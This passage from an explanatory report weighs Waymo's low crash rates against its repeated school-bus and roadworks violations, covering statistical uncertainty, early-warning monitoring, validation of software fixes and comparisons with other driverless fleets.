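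These failures have to be weighed against a crash record that looks very good. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues, who compared Waymo's driverless cars with human benchmarks. The earlier study covered 7.1 million miles and found that the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than for human drivers, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. The later study covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, which is encouraging because intersections are where cars have to obey stop signs.

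Kusano works for Waymo, so studies that use other kinds of data are useful. Di Lillo and colleagues used liability insurance claims, which don't depend on whether the police wrote a report. Their comparison covered 25.3 million miles, adjusted for where the cars drove, and included a separate benchmark for newer human-driven cars with driver-assistance features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results.

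| Comparison group | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | 88% | 92% |
| Newer human-driven vehicles | 86% | 90% |

The small difference between the rows suggests that newer safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage. Both results were statistically significant. NPR reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles had tripled as the company put more cars on the road.

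*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's own latest figures, 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, without confidence intervals. The intervals matter most for serious crashes because there are so few of them. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had 2. The reduction is 90%, but under the usual assumption that crashes happen independently, the 95% interval for the fleet's count runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, which puts the true reduction between 64% and 99%. With 20 crashes instead of an expected 200, the reduction is still 90%, but the interval narrows to between 85% and 94%.

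The comparison also has to use the same kinds of roads. Waymo began offering motorway rides in 2025, after the 7.1-million-mile study and the insurance study were published. Those studies provide good evidence about city streets but very little about motorway roadworks. Reporting also differs, because human drivers don't report every minor collision, while companies that operate driverless cars have stricter reporting duties. Researchers can reduce this difference by counting only crashes above the same threshold of damage or injury.

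### Fewer crashes with the same rule broken repeatedly

A fleet can have an excellent crash record while repeatedly breaking one traffic rule, because most violations don't end in a crash. A fleet that drives two million miles a week covers about 100 million miles a year. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose human drivers would have 300 injury crashes over that distance and the fleet has 60. Suppose also that the fleet illegally passes 500 stopped school buses a year, and that 1 in 1,000 of those violations injures a child. The violations would then add an average of half an injury crash a year, which is too small to detect in the total.

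A low crash rate shows that the fleet causes less harm on average, in the places and conditions where it has driven. Repeated violations around school buses show that a particular safeguard isn't working, which exposes children who rely on it to a risk that isn't visible in the average. If a child were hurt this way, the injury would be one that a simple rule exists to prevent. Even if the crash record indicates that the service as a whole reduces injuries, the violations are relevant to whether the cars should drive near school buses before the company has corrected the fault.

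Waymo says that none of the 23 Austin violations involved a collision, but this is also limited evidence of safety. The chance of a collision per violation could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. According to the recall report, the cars could still detect children while passing the buses, which probably makes the real chance much lower. But including that ability in the safety case would require measuring it in the same situations.

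Waymo has said it is confident that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers. Its safety chief cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin before the district reduced them, and said that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). These totals can't be compared directly, because one counts violations and the other counts encounters. Comparing violations per vehicle could also mislead. In a hypothetical example where only the 10,000 is a reported figure, if 500,000 human drivers committed 10,000 violations a year and 200 robotaxis committed 40, the robotaxis would have ten times as many violations per vehicle. But if each robotaxi met ten times as many stopped buses as a typical driver, the rates per encounter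 would be equal. Waymo's Safety Board considered human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

### Warnings before a crash

An operator can learn about a problem before anyone crashes by counting violations and the errors that precede them.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signs, checked against a survey | Faded, hidden or unfamiliar signs | Temporary signs that nobody has surveyed |
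| Disagreement between map and camera | A missed sign or an outdated map | Errors that both sources share |
| Disagreement between cars at the same sign | A sign that the recogniser misses only at times | A sign that every car misses |
| Late or unusually hard braking | Signs that the car reads too late | Signs that the car never reads |
| Questions to remote assistants | Scenes in which the ADS is often unsure | Confident mistakes |
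| Citations and public complaints | Violations that the company's own checks overlooked | Violations with no witness |

When the map and camera don't match, engineers have to work out which is wrong. If the map is wrong at 1 stop sign in 1,000 and the camera misses 1 in 10,000, map errors outnumber misses by about ten to one. The place and time of each mismatch can help to separate them. If the authority has removed a stop sign, every car that passes will record a mismatch there, whereas misses caused by low sun will occur mainly at certain hours. Engineers still have to look at the pictures, because a recogniser may miss a badly overgrown sign at every hour.

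Comparing reports from different cars is especially useful for a temporary speed limit that isn't on the map. If ten cars pass the roadworks within an hour and nine report a 60 km/h sign, the tenth probably missed it, and the operator can warn the next car before it arrives. If all ten miss the sign, the operator can't detect the error by comparing their reports and needs an independent record, such as the contractor's plan.

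Citations are the crudest of these measures. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district could find violations that a police patrol would have missed. The recall report lists 12 citations related to the software fault up to 14 November 2025, while the district counted 19 violations in its letter six days later. In California, police who saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. A law effective from July 2026 lets officers report such violations to the DMV, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). Texas and Arizona already allowed police to cite the vehicle's owner. Differences in citations between states would therefore reflect the law as well as the driving.

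Waymo's own monitoring found the school-bus fault. It identified the first known incident, on 22 September, without a citation, and engineers noticed the rising rate of violations in October. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first incident. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Eight weeks is a long time to keep driving with a fault that affects children getting off a bus, unless the operator also restricts the cars at school hours.

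A staged release of new software could limit exposure to faults, but it also slows their detection. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 encounters a week with stopped school buses, and new software raises the violation rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If every car had the new software, the chance of at least one violation in a week would be 95%. If only 5% of the cars had it, reaching the same chance would take 20 weeks. One violation would be a good reason to stop the rollout and look at the recordings, but it wouldn't prove that the new software was worse, because the old version would also have about a 26% chance of at least one violation over 3,000 encounters.

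### Miles driven before an update

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. A software release in August changed how they behaved at school buses, so the earlier miles were no longer evidence that the cars would remain stopped for them. Most of the cars' other abilities may have been unaffected, and the earlier crash record was still relevant to those. Nobody could know in advance exactly which evidence would no longer apply, because a change to the cars' predictions about other road users affected whether they obeyed a stop signal.

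The operator should record miles, sign encounters and violations separately for each software version, because a combined total shows only the company's average performance over several years. The hardware matters too, because the November 2026 recalls covered the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, while most of the earlier evidence about buses and roadworks concerns the fifth.

Replaying recorded approaches to school buses could reveal a fault like this if engineers check whether the new software tries to move while the stop arm is out. The replay needs to cover the whole stop, because ending it when the car first stops would have missed the fault in the August release. Once the software tries to move, the recording no longer matches what would have happened, because the real car stayed still. Engineers need simulation or a test track to see what would happen next.

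Showing that a fix works also requires new driving. A fleet that encounters 3,000 stopped buses a week would need 10 weeks without a violation to support a violation rate below 1 in 10,000 encounters. That assumes the operator notices every violation. If it notices only half, the fleet needs twice as many encounters. In its recall report, Waymo says only that validation of the software was successful and doesn't describe the tests.

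In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that Waymo has repeatedly trusted quick fixes too soon. By June 2026 the company had introduced them for school buses, flooded roads and motorway construction zones, and more incidents had followed each one. Koopman questions how Waymo validates its fixes and why it didn't treat them as recalls from the start. He also notes that the recalls came after prominent news stories, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the stories caused them.

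The criticism is strongest for roadworks, where Waymo's restrictions in April didn't prevent the May incidents, and the software it recalled the cars to install in June didn't prevent those in October and November. The school-bus record is more ambiguous, because the known error by a remote assistant in January was not the failure the update addressed. A quick fix can also be better than leaving the old software in place until a complete solution is ready. The safer course is to install the fix and keep the cars away from the hazard until new evidence shows that the fix works, as Waymo is now doing on motorways.

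### Other driverless fleets

Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other fleets are. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, which is too early for the investigation to provide a useful crash rate. Tesla's much larger record with supervised cars includes corrections by human drivers. Amazon's Zoox also claims its technology is safer than human drivers. To assess that claim, an outsider would need the company's driverless miles, its crashes and a comparison with human drivers on the same roads.

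*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes Chen and Shladover's comparison of Waymo in San Francisco with driverless cars from Cruise, supervised automated cars and human Uber drivers. Using one city removes many differences in roads and weather, and ride-hailing drivers are a better comparison for a robotaxi than the average motorist.

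Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate driverless taxis in China, where signs, traffic and reporting rules differ from those in the United States. Comparing their safety with Waymo's would require each company's driverless mileage by city and software version, a shared definition of a reportable crash, and a local benchmark for human drivers. Comparing sign reading would also require counts of the signs the cars encountered and the signs they disobeyed, which even Waymo's detailed crash record doesn't include.
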